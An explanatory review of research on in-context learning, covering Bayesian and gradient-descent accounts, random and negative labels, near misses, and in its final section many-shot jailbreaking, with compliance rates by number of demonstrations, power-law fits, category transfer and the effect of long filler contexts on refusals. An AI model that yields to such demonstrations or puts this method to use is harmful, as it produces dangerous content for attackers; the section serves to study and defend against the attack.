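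This mixed case extends the paper and is not one of its results. Bigelow and colleagues did not test negative evidence, because every label in their experiments favoured the target concept. The extension also implies an odd asymmetry that real models may not show. After 36 fitting examples, one more raises belief from 50% to 52%, while one counterexample lowers it to 44%. The counterexample has three times the effect on the log-odds scale because it both subtracts from the tally and increases the discount on all the other examples.

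### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on five sets of 1,000 statements, each built around a personality or outlook: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether a statement was something it would say, and it had to answer yes or no. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not do well just by learning to agree. The prompt contained up to 128 examples, all answered in character, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random selections for each number of examples.

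They did this with three small chat models, fitting the formula's four numbers separately for each model and persona. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for behaviour, and its responses matched the personas after only a few examples. The fit was looser, at 0.87, for traits that readily appear in models' descriptions of themselves, such as an interest in science.

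These correlations are less impressive than they sound. The researchers held out only steering strengths, usually three neighbouring values at a time, so they tested how well the formula fills gaps in the data, not how well it predicts results for a new persona or a longer prompt. The formula also describes averages over many prompts and can be far off on any single one. Behaviour in these tests rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve, and other theories that produce such a curve might fit about as well. The experiments do show that a few numbers can summarise how examples and steering combine. However, the formula becomes inaccurate when steering is very strong, because the rate of the behaviour then moves towards 50% however many examples the prompt contains.

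Another experiment tested whether examples can override an established meaning. The prompt showed sentences from financial news with their sentiment labels systematically swapped, so the model had to learn a new use for familiar words. Llama-3.1-8B learned it, though it needed many more examples than it had needed for the personas, and the formula again fitted well (0.96).

### Do the updates follow Bayes' rule?

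A Bayesian formula can fit a model's behaviour even if the model isn't performing Bayesian inference. Coin flips allow a stricter test, because the correct posterior is easy to calculate.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the fact that a Bayesian learner can't learn anything from data it has made up itself. Suppose a learner has seen 50 flips and gives heads a probability of 0.7. It now invents 25 more flips from its own predictions and predicts the one after that. In some runs the invented flips will happen to contain many heads, and in others few, but over many runs the average prediction must still be 0.7. This is the martingale property. For any number of steps k, it requires

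p(next item | data so far) = p(item k steps ahead | data so far)

If a learner treats the order of its data as irrelevant, its predictions should not change on average as it adds data it has generated itself. Falck and colleagues tested for this, which is called the martingale property, in models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated another 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

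They have ruled out only exact Bayesian inference, because an approximation could fail the test too. They point out that small errors accumulate over a long run. With a 1% chance of a slip at each of 100 flips, the chance of at least one slip is 63%. So they rely mainly on the shorter runs, where accumulated errors are less able to explain the failures.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favourable conclusion by separating the prior from the update. All the models they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a model that a coin was biased had little effect unless the model had been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Showing the model actual flips worked much better. As few as three brought predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although 100 did not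 close the gap completely. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors rather than faulty updating.

Gupta and colleagues also reversed the evidence partway through, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a run of counterexamples. The first 50 flips came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from one that lands heads 25%. The models adjusted to the switch faster than ordinary Bayesian updating, which gives every flip equal weight. The researchers matched this by multiplying the weight of all earlier flips by a decay factor with each new flip. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. At 0.88, a flip ten places back keeps 28% of its weight, and at 0.47 it keeps almost none. The paper reports that instruction tuning generally makes models discount older flips faster, but this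 happened in only two of its three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In the third, Mistral-7B, the factor rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

If the same decay applied to demonstrations, their order would matter a great deal. If all 36 examples in a prompt counted equally, nine counterexamples would carry 25% of the total weight. With Llama-3.1-8B's decay factor, they would carry 69% if they came last and 2% if they came first. Bigelow and colleagues' formula does not take the order of examples into account.

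A newer test found errors in how models update as well as in their priors. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin flips one at a time. Predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. In another task, the model read a series of film ratings, worked out which of four types of viewer had given them, and predicted that viewer's rating for another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A model can therefore infer the right hypothesis from its context and still fail to use it, so well-chosen examples may not be enough to control its behaviour.

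The best evidence for Bayesian behaviour comes from networks trained specifically to study it. In *In-Context Learning and Bayesian Inference*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal trained transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, on examples from several families of mathematical functions. Wherever they could calculate the Bayesian answer, large enough networks came close to it. Unlike chat models, these networks were trained only on sequences of examples.

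### Learning by gradient descent

Other researchers have studied what calculation the network performs. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, measures the error on each training example and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a transformer does something equivalent while it reads a prompt. In this account, the transformer's weights stay fixed, but its activations behave as though they contained a small temporary model that learns from the examples.

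For a temporary model that predicts Wx from an input x, one step of gradient descent on N examples changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where yᵢ is the correct output for example i and η sets the size of the step. The bracket is the error on that example, so examples that the temporary model already gets right change nothing. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one simplified attention layer, the component that lets each token draw on others in the context, can carry out exactly this step. They then trained such layers on random linear problems, mostly with ten examples each, and found that the trained layers gave almost the same predictions as gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the problem.

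The evidence comes from small networks that only did regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expect gradient descent to explain only part of what larger models do. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the result carries over to language models. The hand-built layer requires some of its weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and those in LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a batch of examples also gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues shuffled eight demonstrations. They regard the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the equivalence even for simple regression, arguing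 that trained transformers use a faster method that accounts for curvature.

The gradient descent and Bayesian explanations of in-context learning can both be partly true, since a step-by-step procedure may end up near the Bayesian answer. A stronger challenge to the idea that models infer a rule comes from an experiment in which the rule was missing from the prompt.

### When the labels are random

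Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points, whereas it should have fallen sharply if models learn the rule from how inputs are paired with labels. This held for six models, including GPT-3, each used in two ways, on up to 26 datasets. In some settings, demonstrations in which every label was wrong kept more than 90% of the benefit of correct ones.

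Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Removing the pairing of inputs with labels eliminated most or all of the benefit of the examples. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly show the model which kind of input to expect, which answers are available and how to lay them out, and that the model already knew how to match inputs to answers.

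This is compatible with the latent-concept account, because Xie and colleagues' theory treats the inputs as evidence too. A page of film reviews can indicate that the task is to judge sentiment, even when half the verdicts are wrong. A learner with a strong prior for the usual meaning of "positive" could also reasonably treat 16 random labels as noise. The swapped-label experiment by Bigelow and colleagues suggests that enough consistent contrary labels override that prior.

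Min and colleagues list exceptions to their own findings. On one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points, and they cite later work in which reversing the labels, instead of randomising them, lowered accuracy substantially. Their models also predate most modern training for assistants, and they tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers. A refusal is free text, although choosing between refusing and complying is somewhat like choosing a label.

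### What each account predicts for a counterexample

Suppose the prompt for the museum's help desk contains two examples. In the first, a visitor asks how old a clock is and gets an answer. In the second, a visitor asks what the clock is worth and gets a polite refusal. Another visitor now asks what a vase is worth.

On the latent-concept account, the refusal is very unlikely under the concept "this desk answers everything", so that concept loses most of its weight when the refusal appears. The weight shifts to concepts such as "this desk doesn't value belongings", provided that the training data contained something similar. Learning from replies marked as wrong also depends on the training data. A model trained on many style guides with good and bad examples should be able to use the mark, but a model without that background imitates the bad reply as it would any other text.

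If Bigelow and colleagues' formula is extended to mixed examples, the refusal counts as one example against "answer everything" and lowers the net tally by one. The result would be the same if the desk had refused to recommend a restaurant. Because the formula compares only two concepts and counts only labels, a near miss has no more effect than any other counterexample.

Like Winston's program, gradient descent can single out the one difference between two similar requests, although this depends on the network representing that difference as a separate feature. Suppose the desk answers a question about a clock's age but refuses to give its value. Each request has two features, whether it concerns a visitor's belongings and whether it asks for a price, so the clock's age is (1, 0) and its value is (1, 1). Answering is +1, refusing is −1, and both weights start at zero. One step with η = 1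 gives weights of ½ × [(1, 0) − (1, 1)] = (0, −½). The shared feature cancels out and only the weight on price changes, so a request to value a vase scores −½, which favours refusing. If the desk had instead refused to give the price of a postcard, (0, 1), the weights would be (½, −½) and the vase would score 0, which favours neither answering nor refusing.

If Min and colleagues are right, the refusal mostly shows the model that refusing is an available response, and it should hardly matter which request was refused. Swapping the two replies, so that the desk valued the clock but refused to date it, should then barely change the response to the vase. The gradient-descent account predicts that the swap would reverse that response.

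## Do language models learn from negative examples?

Most experiments with negative examples use ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice science questions or matching a writing style. Some put the negative examples in the prompt, while others train the model on them, and the training results may not carry over to prompts.

### A new word and twenty labelled cases

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether models can learn an invented word, "bnik", from labelled cases. Each case gave a total and a share of it, such as 15 apples of which Alice has 10, with a label for whether Alice has "bnik of the apples". The prompt contained ten cases that fitted the word and ten that didn't, and the model had to label a new one.

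In each prompt, "bnik" stood for a numerical rule. The researchers measured a rule's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest formula, so "fewer than 5" has a complexity of one and "more than 5 and fewer than 10" has a complexity of three. They tested 18 rules at each level from one to five. Average accuracy fell from 90% on the simplest rules to 74% on the most complex for Qwen2-72B, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B. Guessing would score 50%. Two other models showed the same trend. People also find logically simple concepts easier to learn.

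In Bayesian terms, this bias is a prior that favours short rules. "Answer everything" is a shorter rule for the museum's help desk than "answer everything except requests to value a visitor's belongings". A model with this bias would therefore need more evidence to settle on the rule with the exception.

The experiment can't show how much the negative examples contributed, because every prompt included them. They were also rarely near misses. Wang and colleagues drew them at random from all the cases that didn't fit, with totals from 5 to 100. If the rule is "fewer than 5", only about 2% of those cases have a share of exactly 5, the closest miss, so roughly four prompts in five would not contain one. Near misses are most useful for telling apart rules that give almost the same answers, but the researchers discarded any rule this close to a simpler one, because they couldn't tell from accuracy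 which of the two a model had learned.

A close negative example may also have little effect on a learner that averages its examples. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2024) analyses a learner that represents each class by its centre. The learner combines an estimate of the centre from pre-training with the average of the examples, and this average counts for more as the number of examples grows. When the two classes are equally common and equally spread out, the boundary lies halfway between their centres.

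Suppose that, in He et al.'s model, pre-training has little influence and a prompt contains ten positive examples with the value 10 and ten negative ones with the value 0. The boundary is at 5. Changing one negative example to 8 moves the negative centre to 0.8 and the boundary to 5.4, so the learner still classifies 8 as positive, even though the prompt labels it negative. Winston's program would have changed its rule after one such example. He et al. don't discuss near misses, but this calculation follows from their model. They also found that a network trained only on prompts with equal numbers of positive and negative labels firmly predicted "negative" when a prompt contained only positive examples, which would have made the labels more balanced.

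### Wrong answers beside right ones

Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, did compare prompts with and without negative examples. In one of their tasks, the model had to write a sentence containing five given words. They measured how often it succeeded on 500 sets of words with different prompts:

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
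|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.0% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Two good answers | 77.2% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| One good and one bad answer | 80.1% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| The model's own analysis of the difference | 79.0% | 84.0% | 90.3% |
| Both answers and the analysis | 83.0% | 87.2% | 94.3% |

Showing the model a bad answer alongside a good one helped 2 to 6 percentage points more than showing it two good ones. The smallest gap, for GPT-4, could be due to chance. The paper reports significance tests only for prompts that also had the model analyze what made one answer better before writing its own, so those tests don't isolate the effect of the bad answer.

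Gao and Das also tested questions of taste, using cooking questions from StackExchange and everyday questions from Reddit. The positive example was the answer with the most votes. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 gave ChatGPT's answers an average score of 0.583 when the prompt included two good answers and 0.690 when it included a good answer, a bad one and the analysis. On StackExchange, a measure of similarity to the top-voted answer rose by less than 0.01 for all three models. But in a test that contrasted concise and detailed answers, GPT-3 came closer to the desired answers after two positive examples (0.886) than after one positive and one negative (0.865 at best).

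For Reddit and StackExchange questions, the bad answer was either the lowest-voted human reply or the model's own reply to the same question without examples. The model's own replies worked about as well, and sometimes better. Gao and Das suggest that people often downvote a reply for being rude, which these models seldom are, so the model wouldn't have made that mistake anyway. Its own replies are more likely to show its actual faults, such as a flat, impersonal tone. These replies are close to near misses under Barnwell's definition, which requires that the learner would currently accept the example.

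In mathematics, an answer is either right or wrong. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, gave seven models prompts with eight worked math problems. One version showed only correct answers, another put a wrong answer before each correct one, and a third also explained each mistake. In one example, the wrong answer divides by the number of bags in a box when it should multiply.

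On average, the prompts with unexplained mistakes gave the best results. Llama 3 70B solved 43.9% of a set of competition problems after seeing only correct answers, 48.4% after also seeing unexplained mistakes, and 48.1% when the mistakes came with explanations. On easier school problems, its accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.3% with unexplained mistakes. The advantage remained when the researchers added more correct examples to the prompt without mistakes, so the extra length doesn't explain it.

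Command R, a smaller model, responded differently. Mistakes in the prompt made it better at judging whether an answer to a school problem was correct (its score rose from 50.5 to 64.2) and at correcting wrong answers (from 17.2% to 31.1%), but worse at solving new problems (from 63.1% to 60.5%). On another set of problems, its success rate fell from 77.6% to 70.1%, so a model can evidently learn to recognize mistakes without getting better at avoiding them.

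*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025), by Liang, Ying and colleagues, reports a less favourable result for GPT-3.5-Turbo. One of its baselines showed the model a correct example and a wrong one, and told it to avoid the mistakes in the wrong one. Compared with showing two correct examples, this made no difference on three datasets and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on the other four.

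The studies might disagree because they paired examples differently. Alazraki and colleagues' prompts put a wrong and a right answer to the same question side by side, so only the reasoning differs. In Liang and colleagues' baseline, the two examples answer different questions, which makes the mistake harder to isolate. But the studies also used different models, instructions and numbers of examples, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the closeness of the pairs was the reason.

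### Learning from mistakes without showing them

A prompt can also use mistakes without containing any. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called LEAP, in which the model attempts a few problems with known answers, usually three, 15 times each. It then compares its wrong attempts with the correct answers and writes general lessons, such as to round only at the end of a calculation. The final prompt contains only the correct examples and the lessons.

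On DROP, a test of reasoning about passages of text, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72.1% with correct examples alone to 79.6% with LEAP. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 36.4% to 39.7%. The gains in mathematics were one percentage point or less. Gemini Pro did worse on HotpotQA with LEAP, and Llama-2-70B did worse on both mathematics tests, even when GPT-4 wrote the lessons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method works only with models that are good enough at following instructions.

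They also tried to reproduce contrastive chain-of-thought, an earlier method that does put wrong reasoning in the prompt. After they improved the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text, scores on a mathematics test changed by more than 10 points, and the method did no better than correct examples alone. They conclude that stating the lesson in words is the key to learning from negative examples. Alazraki and colleagues' later results count against this, because examples of mistakes worked slightly better without explanations than with them.

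Liang and colleagues' own method uses a model's past mistakes to choose examples, but keeps the mistakes and any lessons from them out of the prompt. For each new question, it finds the most similar question the model previously got wrong, then looks for a similar question that it got right. The prompt contains only correct examples, some or all of them chosen this way. The better of the method's two versions beat a prompt with two randomly chosen correct examples on all seven datasets, but by only 0.2 to 2.3 points on six of them. On the seventh, which asks for the last letters of words, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.3%. These gains are evidence about choosing good positive examples, but they can't show that a model learns from negative ones, because the mistakes are never in the prompt.

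### When the model copies the mistake

A model may also imitate a wrong answer in its prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *Overthinking the Truth*, using demonstrations that gave wrong labels without marking them as wrong. They swapped the labels consistently, for example by labelling every positive review "negative", and tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets. After 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. With random labels it was 15 points lower, a larger effect than Min and colleagues reported for most of their models.

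To see where the errors came from, the researchers used the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations were true or false. It then diverged sharply at what the paper calls a critical layer, around layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J. With swapped labels, the full model was right 37% of the time, but switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 48%, so the later layers were making the predictions less accurate. With correct labels, the same change lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

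Halawi and colleagues traced part of this effect to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Suppose a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as sports and then asks about beet. These heads attend to the labels that followed the other vegetables and make "sport" more likely for beet. The researchers found five such heads in GPT-J using a toy dataset like this one. Removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across the 14 real datasets and barely reduced accuracy when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

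If a prompt marks an answer as wrong, the model has a reason not to copy it, but it still has to act on the mark. Experiments on forbidden words show that models don't always manage this. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. When the model had originally given the word a probability below 20%, it broke the rule in 5% of samples. When that probability was at least 80%, it did so in 44%. A simple curve fits the averages:

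p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

where P₀ is the word's probability without the instruction. The curve gives 5% at P₀ = 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1, although individual prompts vary widely around it. So the instruction usually works, but less reliably when it has a strong expectation to overcome.

An instruction that named the forbidden word sometimes made that word more probable. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and in 13% of those where it followed it. Most failures instead occurred because the instruction did too little to suppress the word in the last six of the model's 28 layers.

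Models do much better when they have other words to choose from. In the game of Taboo, players must describe a word without using certain related words. According to *Don't Say It!* (2026), gemma-3-4b-it followed the rules in 98.5% of its descriptions when it had the list of forbidden words in advance, compared with 34.0% without it. Given the list, gpt-oss-20b reached 92.3% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the list raised its rate from 24.7% to 72.2%. These are negative instructions rather than negative examples, but a demonstration marked "wrong" also depends on the model suppressing something it has just read in the prompt.

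### Training on wrong answers

The strongest evidence that close negative examples help a language model comes from training. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. They trained one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with wrong answers, each time making the given answers more probable. To choose between the options for a question q, their method, Likra, gives each answer a a likelihood-ratio score:

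score(a) = log p₊(a | q) − log p₋(a | q)

Here p₊ is the probability from the version trained on correct answers, and p₋ is the probability from the version trained on wrong ones. The method picks the option with the highest score.

In one multiple-choice question about which substance is a compound, the right answer is table salt and one wrong option is salt water. Suppose the first version gives table salt a log-probability of −4.0 and salt water −3.8. On its own, it would choose salt water. If the second version gives them −6.0 and −3.0, subtracting these from the first version's values gives table salt a score of 2.0 and salt water −0.8, so table salt wins. The subtraction corrects the answer because the second version favours the tempting wrong option more strongly than the first does.

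Hamdan and Yuret tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best way to complete a passage:

| Model | Benchmark | Base model | Trained on correct answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
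| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement on ARC came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers raised Mistral-7B's score by nearly 15 percentage points, with only eight more weight updates. Doubling the number of correct answers in ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point on average. The jump was about the same size when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the model trained on correct answers with the base model, so training on correct answers had contributed little to it.

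They then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question about compounds, the wrong answer could be "salt water" (from the same question), "reduce the energy requirements" (from a different ARC question) or "is playing the piano" (from another benchmark). More plausible wrong answers helped more, but even the unrelated ones brought accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66% for training on correct answers alone and 81% for Likra with wrong options from the same question.

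To find out why, Hamdan and Yuret tracked the probabilities of answers to the test questions. Training on correct answers made the right answer more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, even though the model trained this way had seen no correct answers during fine-tuning. They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the base model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

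It's surprising that unrelated answers helped at all. This may be because a model trained on them learns to ignore the question, so subtracting its score would remove the advantage of common phrases. That effect has little to do with learning from mistakes. It can't explain the further 11 points from plausible wrong answers, though some of those points may come from learning how test writers phrase wrong options.

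Their use of "near miss" is also looser than Winston's. "Salt water" is a plausible mistake, but it differs from "table salt" in more than one respect, and nobody designed it to isolate a single feature. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, and the two-model arrangement can't easily generate text. The most important difference from a prompt with a few counterexamples is that the wrong answers changed the weights. The learning took about a hundred examples and several updates, and produced a separate model for recognising errors.

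### Does closeness matter in a prompt?

None of these prompt experiments varied only how close a negative example was to a positive one. Gao and Das came nearest when they replaced low-voted human answers with the model's own, but the two kinds of answer differ in many ways besides closeness, and the results were similar.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), Spangher, Ho and colleagues found almost no benefit from labelled examples of either kind. They gave a model a definition of a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and had it label a set of texts. A second model saw the labelled texts and tried to write a prompt that would produce the same labels. The first model then applied the new prompt to other texts, and the researchers measured how much the resulting labels had in common with those from the original definition. They measured this in bits,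 with a maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no label.

The researchers added two texts labelled "yes" and two labelled "no" to the definition of each of 449 criteria. The average score rose by 0.006 bits for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B and fell slightly for three smaller models. With each of the two larger models, just over 40 criteria improved by more than the measurement noise, but only four improved with both, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers tried nine other ways of choosing or writing the examples, and none worked better.

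However, the model itself labeled these examples. It had already rejected the texts marked "no", so they were unlikely to correct a mistaken idea of the criterion. In the number game, this would be like telling a learner that 37 doesn't fit when none of the rules it was considering included 37. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of negative examples that the model would have got wrong.

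So a bad answer in a prompt can help more than another good one, but no one has tested whether near misses help more than other negative examples in prompts. A direct test could use the number game. Every prompt would include 16 as a number that fits the rule. Half the prompts would also include 24 as a number that doesn't fit, and the other half would include 37 instead. The model would then judge whether 32 and 40 fit. If models use near misses as Tenenbaum's account predicts, 24 should make them much more confident that 32 fits and 40 doesn't, while 37 should change their answers very little.

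## What do many demonstrations of compliance do to a trained refusal?

If every demonstration in a prompt shows an assistant answering a harmful request, the prompt contains no negative examples, and only the model's training favours a refusal. Many-shot jailbreaking uses prompts like this, so it measures how many demonstrations of compliance a trained refusal can withstand.

The method needs long prompts. According to Anthropic's research announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, models could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. About a year later, some could take in a million or more.

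### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

The original measurements come from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which mainly tested Claude 2.0, a 2023 model that Anthropic has since replaced. One test used harmful requests in four categories, with demonstrations from the same category as the final request. Responses that were not refusals were counted by a classifier that had matched human labels on 98% of 2,000 test answers.

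| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The paper summarises its attack as failing completely with 5 demonstrations and working consistently with 256, but the number needed depends on the behaviour. After 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still refused about 61% of the violent or hateful requests. In another test, the demonstrations answered harmless questions with insults. About 8 of these were enough to make the model insult the user half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%.

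After more than 128 demonstrations, four other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, also expressed psychopathic attitudes in nearly 100% of their answers to yes-or-no questions. These questions resemble the ones Bigelow and colleagues used, and they are weaker evidence about refusals because the model only has to choose between two words.

### The power law

Between one and eight demonstrations, the compliance rates hardly change. To find out whether the examples were already having an effect, Anil and colleagues computed the probability of specific harmful answers instead of sampling responses. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, so lower values mean that the harmful answer is more likely, and found that the average over many requests followed a power law:

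−log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations) = Cn^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly further demonstrations take effect, and K is a floor. If K were 0.7, for example, the probability would never exceed about 50%, however long the prompt. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and steepness α. The formula gives an infinite value at zero demonstrations, so the paper also tries a version that stays finite there.

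Safety training could change either the intercept or the slope, with very different results. In the hypothetical figures below, K is zero and the first model has C = 4 and α = 0.5. The second model has C doubled to 8, and the third instead has α halved to 0.25.

| Demonstrations | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
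| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

The second model looks far safer than the first on a short prompt, but an attacker can cancel the difference by using four times as many demonstrations. The third looks no safer than the first on a short prompt but resists attack much better on a long one. A test with few or no demonstrations would therefore rank the second model above the third, which is the wrong order for long prompts.

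Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six harmless benchmarks, including trivia and common-sense questions. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same in-context learning that lets a model pick up a newsletter editor's style from three notices. If so, it may be hard to block the jailbreak without damaging the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and that probability rose more steeply as demonstrations were added. However, the paper's appendix uses a single slope for all sizes of an older model family on two harmless benchmarks, so larger models may not learn faster from examples on every task.

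### How broad a rule does the model infer?

Demonstrations of compliance can be consistent with several rules. If they all concern discrimination, the rule might be "answer requests about discrimination" or "answer everything". Anil and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after demonstrations from other categories. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone did not transfer to deception. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception.

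A learner that follows Tenenbaum's size principle would also treat the narrow set this way. If the four categories are equally large, each discrimination example is four times as likely under the narrow rule as under "answer everything", so more of them strengthen the evidence for the narrow rule. A single example from another category rules out the narrow rule, much as an arch with a wedge on top made Winston's program widen its description of an arch.

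The size principle doesn't easily explain the results with the varied set, though. "Answer everything except deception" also fits those demonstrations, and it covers only three of the four categories, so each example is 4/3 times as likely under it as under "answer everything". Twenty examples would be about 315 times as likely under the rule with the exception, and further examples should make the model less willing to deceive. But when Anil and colleagues left out each of the four categories in turn, harmful answers in the missing category kept increasing with the number of demonstrations, though in most categories they remained less frequent than after matching demonstrations. The model may give very little prior weight to a rule with an arbitrary exception, which would fit the preference for short rules that Wang and colleagues found with "bnik". Or it may not use the size principle here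 at all.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve rules, is that the discrimination examples failed because they showed the wrong kind of answer. The paper's sample answer about discrimination is an argued paragraph, while those for the other three categories are numbered steps. The evidence for the failure is also thin, because the paper shows the narrow condition for only one pair of categories.

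Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, provide a partial test with newer Llama and Qwen models and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared sets of demonstrations from single topics, such as cybersecurity or privacy, with a set that mixed topics. The mixed set was not consistently more effective. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, or better, and in some models so did meaningless filler text. Compliance depended mostly on the length of the context. If filler can weaken a refusal, then a refusal can weaken without the model inferring any rule about harmful requests, broad or narrow.

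However, in Kim and colleagues' main experiments, an instruction before the demonstrations gave the model a role to play. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. Long contexts may therefore have made the models worse at resisting the role-play instruction, without the demonstrations teaching them anything. Kim and colleagues also took their demonstrations from public datasets, which the models may have seen in safety training, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

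The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no assistant training, behaved more as the inference account predicts. Harmful demonstrations made it more compliant and harmless ones did not. In the instruction-tuned version, harmful demonstrations had less effect than in the base model and harmless ones had more. So breadth of topic may matter only in some models, but neither study varied breadth alone.

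### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during Claude's ordinary safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt had few demonstrations, but the slope did not flatten. This is the change from the first model to the second in the table of hypothetical models.

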